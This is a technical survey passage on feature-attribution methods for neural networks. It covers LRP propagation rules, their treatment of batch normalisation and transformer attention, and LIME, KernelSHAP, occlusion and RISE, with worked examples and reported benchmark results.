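Every row adds up to 1, so conservation gives no basis for choosing between the rules. The z⁺ scores suggest that the second input played no part, although setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3. The basic rule shows the second input's full negative contribution, but its scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.45, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, and the basic rule would split the same relevance of 1 into 30 and −29.

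In a ReLU network, the basic rule is a gradient method. Suppose the relevance of each neuron equals its output times the derivative $g_j$ of the logit with respect to that output. Then $R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j}\, y_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, which is the input times the derivative of the logit with respect to that input. The same relation holds at every layer down to the pixels, so the final relevance map is the image multiplied by its gradient. This map is therefore noisy in the same way as gradient maps, which is the main practical reason for using the γ- and z⁺-rules in deep image classifiers.

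### Layers that need their own decision

The first layer of a ReLU network receives pixels, whereas deeper layers receive activations of zero or more. Most networks first subtract an average colour from the pixels, so a pixel of that colour has a value of zero and would get no relevance under the basic rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) follows the usual practice of giving the first convolution a rule that uses the lowest and highest permitted pixel values, $l_i$ and $h_i$. This rule replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with $(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}$ for a positive weight and $(x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}$ for a negative one. Both are at least zero, and a black pixel can receive relevance through its negative weights.

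**Pooling.** Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling returns its largest input, and that input usually receives all the relevance, as it does in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026). In a window with the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, the 4 receives all the relevance, even though removing it would lower the output only to 3.

**Skip connections.** Relevance has to be split between a block and the skip connection around it. The basic rule can split it in proportion to the values they supply, as it does for the inputs to a single neuron. If the block supplies 3 and the skip connection −2, the values sum to 1, so the two receive 3 and −2 times the relevance of the neuron that adds them.

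**Biases.** A bias contributes to the output but belongs to no input. With a bias of 1, the example neuron outputs 2, and the basic rule gives the inputs 1.5 and −1. The remaining 0.5 stays with the bias, so the pixel scores no longer add up to the logit. Spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs restores the total, but *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be unstable. An input of zero may receive relevance, and the next step back divides that relevance by zero (or by a tiny ε), so the scores explode.

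**Gates.** EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, multiplies each feature map by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed by a small side network. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) assigns all the relevance to the feature map and none to the gate. A feature that matters only because it increases another feature's gate value therefore receives no relevance through that gate. The same choice has larger consequences in transformers.

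### Two ways of writing the same network

Batch normalisation raises a different problem. In a trained network it computes $\mathrm{BN}(y) = g\,\frac{y-\mu}{s} + h$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the stored mean and standard deviation and $g$ and $h$ are learned. A convolution followed by such a layer computes exactly the same function as a single convolution with the weights and bias

$$w' = \frac{g}{s}\, w, \qquad b' = \frac{g}{s}(b-\mu) + h .$$

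The two versions can still produce different maps. Suppose a batch normalisation layer adds 1 to the example neuron's output, making it 2, and the z⁺-rule distributes a relevance of 1, counting the added constant as a contribution. In the separate version, the neuron and the constant each contribute 1 to the normalisation layer, so half the relevance reaches the neuron and its first input scores 0.5. In the merged version, a single neuron has the contributions 3, −2 and 1, so the first input scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The scores differ because the separate version subtracts 2 from 3 before comparing the result with the constant, while the merged version ignores the −2.

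The basic rule gives the first input 1.5 either way, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this property, called implementation invariance, one of their axioms. The rules that separate positive from negative contributions violate it.

Batch normalisation is easy to merge into a convolution when it directly follows it, as in ResNet. DenseNet puts the normalisation first, then a ReLU, then the convolution, and many blocks share the same inputs. Pahde and colleagues swap the first two steps by giving the ReLU a different threshold, then merge the normalisation into the convolution that follows. They compared maps before and after merging on 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for a standard set of rules built around the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Faithfulness is the average fall in the output as the highest-scored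 regions are replaced with blurred ones, and localisation is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Higher is better for both.

| Network | Faithfulness, separate | Faithfulness, merged | Localisation, separate | Localisation, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
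| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The scores in each pair are for the same function, so they differ only because of how the network is written. Merging usually helps, but on EfficientNet it made both scores worse with these rules. With another standard set of rules, it improved both, from 0.28 to 0.30 and from 0.69 to 0.79. A paper therefore needs to report whether it used merging, and one cannot assume that the merged map is the right one.

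Rao and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. They modified VGG19 so that part of the image had no connection to the logit, then added two neurons that both summed up this part, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel, so no output changes. Suppose they contribute 97 and −97 to the example neuron. The basic rule assigns them relevance of 97 and −97, which cancels further back. The z⁺-rule ignores the −97 and assigns 97 per cent of the relevance to pixels that cannot influence the output. In the experiment, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected part after the change. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, so the example is weak evidence about typical error. But it shows that a z⁺ map does not prove that the highlighted pixels had any effect.

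### Why transformers break conservation

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the problems with layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers to two components, layer normalisation and attention. The paper starts from input times gradient, since this is the basic propagation rule in ReLU networks, and checks whether the relevance going into each component matches the relevance coming out.

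Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. The inputs 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6. Doubling every input changes nothing, and input times gradient, summed over the inputs, measures exactly the response to such a proportional change. The sum is therefore almost zero, whatever relevance arrived from above. In the formula of Ali and colleagues,

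$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant inside the layer. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance survives. Batch normalisation, with its stored statistics, escapes this.

Attention causes a different error because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. For a product $p \cdot v$, input times gradient assigns the full $pv$ to each factor, so the total doubles. The softmax that produces the weights then changes the total again. For centred inputs, Ali and colleagues calculate the net error as twice a term that depends on the covariance between the attention logits and the contents of the tokens. This error can be positive or negative, so some attention heads get too much relevance and others too little.

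On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the input-times-gradient scores should have summed to the output, but their sum was almost anticorrelated with it.

### Repairs for attention and normalisation

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. Both components then become linear, and the basic rule conserves relevance apart from the biases. The change takes a few lines of code. The user blocks the gradient through those quantities and computes input times gradient as before.

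One test of propagation rules for attention and layer normalisation starts with a sentence of "unknown" markers, restores the words in order of relevance, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, plain input times gradient scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing only the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, also a set of film reviews, fixing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while fixing both raised it to 0.939. Most of the gain thus came from layer normalisation.

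With the attention weights fixed, the relevance map explains the output given where the model attended, but assigns no relevance for influencing those weights. For example, a word in a question that directs the model to the right sentence of a passage receives no relevance for doing so.

The method of Chefer and colleagues, described in the section on attention maps, does send relevance through the softmax. It passes each output's relevance unchanged to the corresponding attention logit. For each product, it rescales the relevance of the two factors so that the total stays the same. After gradient weighting and rollout, the result is no longer an LRP map and shows only positive evidence.

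Achtibat and colleagues object to the softmax step for the same reason they object to spreading biases. A softmax over $N$ logits that are all zero returns $1/N$, so a logit of zero can receive relevance, and the next step back divides by zero. When they used this step on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, the scores reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$ and the map looked like random noise. They used their own rules for all the other layers, so the result is evidence against the softmax step, not the complete method of Chefer and colleagues, which gives usable maps on ViT-B/16 in the 2026 comparison described below.

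AttnLRP, their alternative, keeps the normalisation fixed but propagates through attention with two new rules. Each factor of a product gets half the relevance, which removes the doubling. For the softmax, with logits $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$,

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

The rule treats part of the softmax output as a bias, which absorbs relevance. With logits 2 and 0, the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first logit gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second gets 0, and the remaining 0.76 is lost. In this example, more relevance is lost as the attention becomes more concentrated, which is perhaps reasonable because small changes to the logits then have little effect on the outputs. But adding the same constant to both logits changes their relevance, even though the softmax outputs stay the same. Logits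 of 3 and 1, for example, receive 0.36 and −0.12.

Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations of vision transformers by setting pixels to zero in order of relevance, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least, and measuring the area between the two logit curves. A larger area indicates a better explanation.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
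| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Fixed attention, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Fixed attention, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B/16, changing the rule for the ordinary linear and convolutional layers added 3.53, while propagating through the softmax added 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed matters. They chose γ (0.25 for convolutions, 0.05 for linear layers) by searching with the same kind of removal test, and warn that other models may need different values.

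### Language models

How the softmax and gates are treated matters much more in language models. Achtibat and colleagues tested three models, starting from fixed attention and replacing one kind of rule at a time. For LLaMa 2-7b, they measured the area between the two removal curves when the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they took correctly answered questions about a passage and counted how often the highest-scored token was in the marked answer.

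| Rules | LLaMa 2-7b | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gates and attention weights fixed | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP rules in attention | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in gated MLPs | 10.93 | 0.78 | no such layer |
| Also in expert routing | no such layer | 0.96 | no such layer |

The gains from the new rules depend on the architecture. The rules hardly matter for Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention and ordinary MLPs. They help more with LLaMa 2, which also multiplies two streams inside each MLP. Mixtral adds a router, a small layer with a softmax that decides which of several sub-networks process a token, and the rule for that layer alone produced about two fifths of Mixtral's improvement. The question-answering score measures plausibility, since a model may also use words outside the marked answer, but the removal test on LLaMa 2 gave a consistent result.

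Transformers contain other operations that early versions of LRP left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs. The MLPs' smooth activation functions are not piecewise linear like a ReLU, so input times gradient does not conserve relevance through them. The usual fix passes each output's relevance unchanged to its single input. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignored the positional encoding, which represents where each token stands. Part of the relevance belongs to a token's position rather than its content, so a method that leaves this part out violates conservation.

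### How far localisation depends on the rule

Rao and colleagues varied γ on VGG19 and ResNet-152 while keeping the network and images the same. They tried γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as the z⁺-rule, which is the limit as γ goes to infinity. They joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map would score 0.25.

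When γ was 0.01 or less, the maps located the right photograph poorly, especially when Rao and colleagues computed them down to the pixels. When γ was 0.1 or more, localisation was high at every depth of both networks. With the z⁺-rule in the convolutions, LRP beat every other method they tested. Input times gradient, which is effectively LRP with γ = 0, did badly at the pixel level. A claim that LRP localises well is therefore incomplete without the value of γ.

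Their explanation makes the high scores less impressive. The basic rule already localises well at the last convolutional layer. If every earlier layer passes on only positive contributions, each region keeps its sign from the last layer down to the pixels. The pixel map is then largely a more detailed version of the last layer's relevance map, and it omits the negative contributions from the layers in between. The score cannot penalise this omission because it counts only positive relevance.

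Architecture also matters, mainly through batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues blurred input-times-gradient maps to average out the noise. This greatly improved localisation on VGG19, which has no batch normalisation, but hardly at all on ResNet-152. When they repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, the improvement disappeared. They suggest that batch normalisation centres activations around zero, making the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary and moving much of the evidence into the biases, which input times gradient cannot show.

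Pahde and colleagues found a similar dependence on γ for other criteria. They gave VGG-13 separate values of γ for early, middle and late convolutions and for the classifier layers, and tried 2,592 combinations, half of them with merged batch normalisation. The best combination was different for faithfulness, localisation and complexity. Stability under small changes to the image depended mainly on γ in the first three convolutions.

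### A sharper version of the αβ-rule

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace a path from the output to the pixels. The turn passes to the other player whenever the path follows a negative weight. A pixel's score is the weighted share of paths that end there on one player's turn minus the weighted share that end there on the other's. In one version of the game, the players choose among a neuron's inputs in proportion to the inputs' contributions. The paper proves that this version reproduces the αβ-rule exactly in ReLU networks.

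The game has a temperature $\tau$ that makes these choices sharper or more even, in effect by raising each contribution to the power $1/\tau$ before dividing the relevance. Positive contributions of 3 and 1 get 75 and 25 per cent of the relevance at $\tau = 1$, which is the ordinary rule, and 90 and 10 per cent at $\tau = 0.5$. On transformers, the method holds attention and normalisation fixed, as Ali and colleagues do.

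The paper tuned every method with adjustable settings on 50 validation images, trying 2,021 configurations in total, and tested the chosen ones on 565 other images. These are the results for ViT-B/16, with settings chosen for localisation. The first column of numbers is the share of relevance inside the object's outline. The second is the area under the curve of the model's output as the first 20 per cent of pixels are removed. The third is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image. Lower is better for the second and third columns.

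| Method | Localisation | Pixel removal | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-rule (2, 1) at τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Sharpened version, τ = 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 7.60 | 1.062 |

The sharpened version also reduces the weight of tokens whose attention logits are uncertain, but temperature alone has a large effect. With the other settings kept close to their chosen values, localisation fell from 0.723 at $\tau = 0.3$ to 0.461 at $\tau = 1$. The same settings still led in localisation on PASCAL VOC without further tuning, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

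The sharpened version also located objects best on the two convolutional networks, clearly on VGG-16 (0.685, against 0.613 for the ε-rule) but only narrowly on ResNet-50 (0.719, against 0.711 for the γ-rule). The ordinary LRP rules did better in the pixel-removal test on all three networks. Even with the game's settings chosen for faithfulness, the removal score on ViT-B/16 was 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's. Concentrating relevance on a few strong routes keeps more of it on the object, but apparently discards evidence that the network uses.

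### What the software can see

An LRP library has to find each operation before it can apply a rule. Many libraries attach their rules to the layer objects in a model's code, but some operations have no such object. The addition in a skip connection is often written as a plus sign, and the code may call an activation function directly. Pahde and colleagues used zennit, a library for PyTorch, and needed an extra component so that it could detect the skip connections of ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet. A single ReLU object used in several places in a network also causes difficulty, because the library has to keep the activations from each place separate. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image, also uses layer-specific rules and faces similar problems.

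*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that PyTorch-like software records to compute gradients, rather than on layer objects. It goes backwards through this graph and normally processes an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. It can therefore treat an addition written as a plus sign like any other operation. The user still has to decide how a product, a softmax or a bias should divide its relevance, and two equivalent networks can still have different graphs.

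## What local surrogate and masking methods need from the model

Local surrogate and masking methods use only the model's outputs, so they don't need a target layer or propagation rules. But the user has to decide how to divide the input into parts and what to replace a removed part with, and both choices affect the scores.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. On an image it works like this:

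1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into $M$ segments, or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the image, typically 1,000. In each copy it switches off a random selection of segments by replacing their pixels with a fill value. A vector $z$ records the selection, with $z_j = 1$ if segment $j$ is still visible and 0 if not.
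3. The model scores every copy for the class in question.
4. Each copy receives a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. A weighted linear regression predicts the model's scores from $z$. The coefficient of a segment becomes the attribution of all its pixels.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j z_j\Big)^2 + \Omega(w), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,x_z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

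where $x_z$ is the altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of non-zero coefficients. The usual software instead applies ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little, according to Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*.

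Suppose an input has two segments, and the model's output is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. Separately, the segments add 0.4 and 0.2 to the output. Together they add 0.8, so 0.2 comes from their interaction, which the surrogate's linear regression has no term for.

LIME's coefficients depend on $\sigma$. When $D^2$ is the number of missing segments and there is no penalty, $\sigma = 1$ gives the four copies weights of 0.14, 0.37, 0.37 and 1, and the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.35. A very large $\sigma$ gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, and a very small one gives 0.6 and 0.4.

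### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights from game theory instead of choosing them by hand. The Shapley value divides the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a prediction, it adds the features in every possible order, records how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages these changes. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are visible,

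$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the example, the first segment raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5 if it is added first and from 0.3 to 0.9 if it is added second. Its value is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.5. The second segment raises the output by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.4 if it is added second, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Each value includes half of the 0.2 increase that occurs only when both segments are present.

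KernelSHAP obtains these values from the same kind of regression as LIME, with no penalty and with weights that depend only on the number $s$ of visible features:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

With four features, the weight is 0.25 for one or three visible features and 0.125 for two. LIME gives little weight to copies with few visible features, while KernelSHAP weights them as heavily as copies with few missing features. For $s = 0$ and $s = M$ the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match the output exactly when all features are missing and when all are visible. In the example, the coefficients must therefore sum to 0.8. The two remaining observations alone would give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2, whose sum is 0.2 too low. The regression splits this difference equally between the coefficients, which again gives 0.5 and 0.3.

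These weights guarantee three properties. The scores satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients scores do, with the fully masked input as the baseline. A feature that is already absent from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's coefficients at $\sigma = 1$ violate completeness because they sum to about 0.9, more than the actual rise.

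The full guarantee requires all $2^M$ combinations. With a random sample of combinations, the scores still have the right sum, but the individual values are estimates.

### Changing the fill value

Suppose the first segment in the example contains a black dog, the second contains its red collar, and the fill value was grey. If the fill is black instead, covering the dog leaves a dark, dog-shaped patch. The output may then rise from 0.3 to 0.6 when only the collar is visible, and from 0.1 to 0.3 when neither segment is visible. The two outputs with the dog visible stay at 0.5 and 0.9.

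The dog's Shapley value is now the average of 0.5 − 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.6, which is 0.25. The collar's is the average of 0.6 − 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.5, which is 0.35. The collar now ranks above the dog, although the photograph and the model are the same. Both sets of values satisfy all three properties, because the properties concern only how to divide the outputs, not the choice of fill value, which affects the outputs.

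Lindl and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph that a network classified as a band-aid, and tried eight fill colours for the masked segments, including black and the segment's mean colour. None of the colours made the band-aid the top segment. The researchers observe that LIME struggles when the fill resembles the segment it replaces or when the segment's outline reveals its content. When they instead used LaMa, an inpainting network that fills the gaps with a plausible background, the band-aid ranked first.

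Inpainting can restore the object it is meant to remove, because segments often miss a few pixels at the object's edge. In one photograph, LaMa redrew the rose hips from such remnants. Lindl and colleagues therefore widen each masked area by a few pixels. With inpainting, the explanation also depends on a second neural network, and the average time per explanation rises from 4.4 to about 12 seconds.

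### Occlusion and RISE

The occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* moved a grey square across the image, covering one region at a time. In the two-segment example, occlusion gives the first segment a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the second a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The scores sum to 1.0 because each segment gets full credit for the combination.

Duplicate evidence causes the opposite error. Suppose a photograph shows two sheep, and the model outputs 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Covering only one sheep leaves the output at 0.9, so each sheep scores zero, but each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

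RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image $I$ by random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is a pixel and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. The smooth edges avoid sharp artificial outlines, and the offset lets the map vary within a cell.

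The score estimates the model's average output when pixel $\lambda$ is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation ignores the intermediate mask values created by enlarging the masks. With simple on-off masks, the first segment in the example scores 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and the second scores 0.6.

| Method | First segment | Second segment | A third segment with no effect |
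|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

In RISE, a segment that has no effect on the output still receives a score equal to the model's average output over the masked inputs. A single score therefore does not measure a segment's contribution, and only the differences between scores in the same map are informative.

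### Four requirements and their cost

All these methods need a model that accepts queries, a score to explain, a division of the input into features, and a fill value. They can therefore explain a random forest or a commercial model available only through an interface. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the score to be 1 when the model predicts the class and 0 otherwise, but this score does not register changes too small to alter the prediction.

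The division into features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the colour of the whole image, which no set of visible and hidden segments can show.

This generality requires many queries. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks with VGG-16 and 8,000 with ResNet-50. Their occlusion test moved a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224 × 224 image. Jia and colleagues also used 4,000 masks per image in their wafer study, where RISE served as a control across architectures. Attention rollout needed one forward pass in the same study. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes. RISE with 4,000 masks therefore needs more than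 a thousand times the computation of a gradient map.

The gap in measured time is smaller, probably because a graphics processor processes many masked copies at once. Nishankar and colleagues report averages of 26.5 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, 670 for RISE, 1,488 for LIME and 11,011 for occlusion. These figures depend heavily on settings such as the step size of the occluding square. The timings for the fast methods are rough, since SmoothGrad is listed as faster than the plain gradient (20.9 milliseconds against 31.9) even though it averages many gradients. On satellite and aerial images, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measured 28.63 seconds for LIME and 0.38 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

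### How segments affect repeated runs of LIME

Two runs of LIME on the same image can disagree because each draws its own random copies. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much this disagreement depends on how the image is divided into segments. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. For each way of dividing the page, they ran LIME repeatedly with the same image, model and settings, and computed the average rank correlation between the runs. They also recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear fit explains.

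| Division of the page | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels from Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| Superpixels from SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around detected text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Quickshift and SLIC are the standard segmentation algorithms for photographs. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to segments that follow the structure of a document, but this cannot fully explain them, because the 4 × 4 grid cuts through the text and is the most consistent. The number of segments probably matters more, since a regression with 16 coefficients needs fewer copies than one with hundreds, and consistency fell in their data as the number of segments grew. Even the best linear fit leaves more than 40 per cent of the variation unexplained.

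Lindl and colleagues found LIME much more stable on photographs. They explained each of 100 ImageNet images ten times with fixed segments and measured a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88, twice the Quickshift figure for documents. But they ranked only the ten segments with the largest average weights, whereas Telnoff and colleagues ranked all of them, including many whose order is mostly noise. Inpainting reduced W to 0.852 with LaMa and to 0.723 with an older model.

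Fewer, larger segments make LIME more repeatable, but they can hide a small feature. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals the category, and classifiers are known to use it. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC segments, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the code with the surrounding background. Because they selected the 15 documents by the text-box result, the count excludes any cases in which SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed.

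How the image is divided may matter more than which method is used. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested variants of RISE with different segmentations, masks and formulas for turning outputs into scores. The segmentation had a significant effect, but the scoring formula made little difference.

### Sampling error in RISE and KernelSHAP

With 4,000 masks, RISE averages about 2,000 outputs for each pixel. If these outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.007, so a small object that changes the output by less than that is hard to distinguish from noise. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE maps can be noisy, especially when the objects in an image differ in size.

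Finer masks alone do not solve the problem. Jia and colleagues tried grids of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. They used the same pixel-removal test as on the wafer maps, where lower scores are better. From the coarsest grid to the finest, the scores were 0.656, 0.989 and 0.914 for ViT-Tiny, and 0.938, 0.960 and 0.939 for DenseNet121. The first score in each series comes from 200 images and the others from 50. They also did not test different numbers of masks, although the finest grid has 16 times as many cells as the coarsest.

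Researchers can measure KernelSHAP's error directly on models whose exact Shapley values they can compute. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) did this with an estimator similar to KernelSHAP on kernel models, which allow a fast exact calculation. With 10 features, 200 sampled feature combinations reduced the error to about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 after 200 samples and still above 1 after 10,000, and it approached 0.05 only after 100,000. An image with 50 segments is not unusual, though the number of samples it needs also depends on how strongly the segments interact.

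Results are similar for neural networks on tabular data. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for networks on three datasets, and KernelSHAP ran out of memory before its estimates matched them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, also found that LIME and KernelSHAP explanations get worse as the number of features and interactions grows.

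Most of KernelSHAP's error is random variation between samples rather than systematic bias, according to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020). More queries therefore reduce the error, as does paired sampling, which queries the model on each combination of features together with its complement.

### Correlated features

What counts as a "missing" feature is a matter of definition that more queries to the model cannot settle. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions. The method can insert one fixed reference value, average over replacement values drawn without regard to the visible features (the marginal version), or average over values that occur together with the visible features (the conditional version). The marginal and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

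Suppose a table has columns for age and year of birth, and a model outputs the age column unchanged. For a person ten years older than average, the marginal version assigns 10 to age and 0 to year of birth. In the conditional version, year of birth reveals age, so knowing either column raises the expected output by 10 and each scores 5. The marginal version credits only the column the model uses, while the conditional version also credits year of birth because it carries the same information.

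The marginal version has a drawback too, because it queries the model about people whose age and year of birth contradict each other, and the training data doesn't determine how a model should respond to them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional expectation, but suggest assuming that features are independent to make the calculation practical. For images, inpainting is closer to the conditional version because the fill depends on what is still visible.

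### Masked regions in convolutional networks and transformers

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how the fill itself affects an image classifier's predictions. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, which shifted towards a few classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most predictions were largely unrelated to the original content. LIME and RISE commonly hide about half the image, so many of their queries may fall in this range.

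A vision transformer with a CLS token needs no fill value for hidden patches. Each token carries the position of its patch, so one can drop the hidden patches' tokens and run the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and most of its predictions stayed the same with large parts of the image missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further examples in which vision transformers still recognise the object and ResNet-50 does not. These comparisons change both the network and the method of removal, so they don't show that a transformer works equally well when patches are replaced with black squares.

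The bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight fill colours and compared the top-scored regions for each pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. Removing LIME's top-scored regions also changed ResNet-50's predictions no sooner than removing random regions. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, removing LIME's regions changed predictions clearly sooner than removing random ones. Agreement across colours is trivially perfect for ViT-S because dropping tokens involves no fill colour.

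Dropping tokens makes these methods less general. It requires control over the forward pass, so it cannot be used through an interface that accepts only complete images, and the hidden regions must follow patch boundaries. Swin's windows and merging steps require a full grid, so its tokens cannot simply be dropped.

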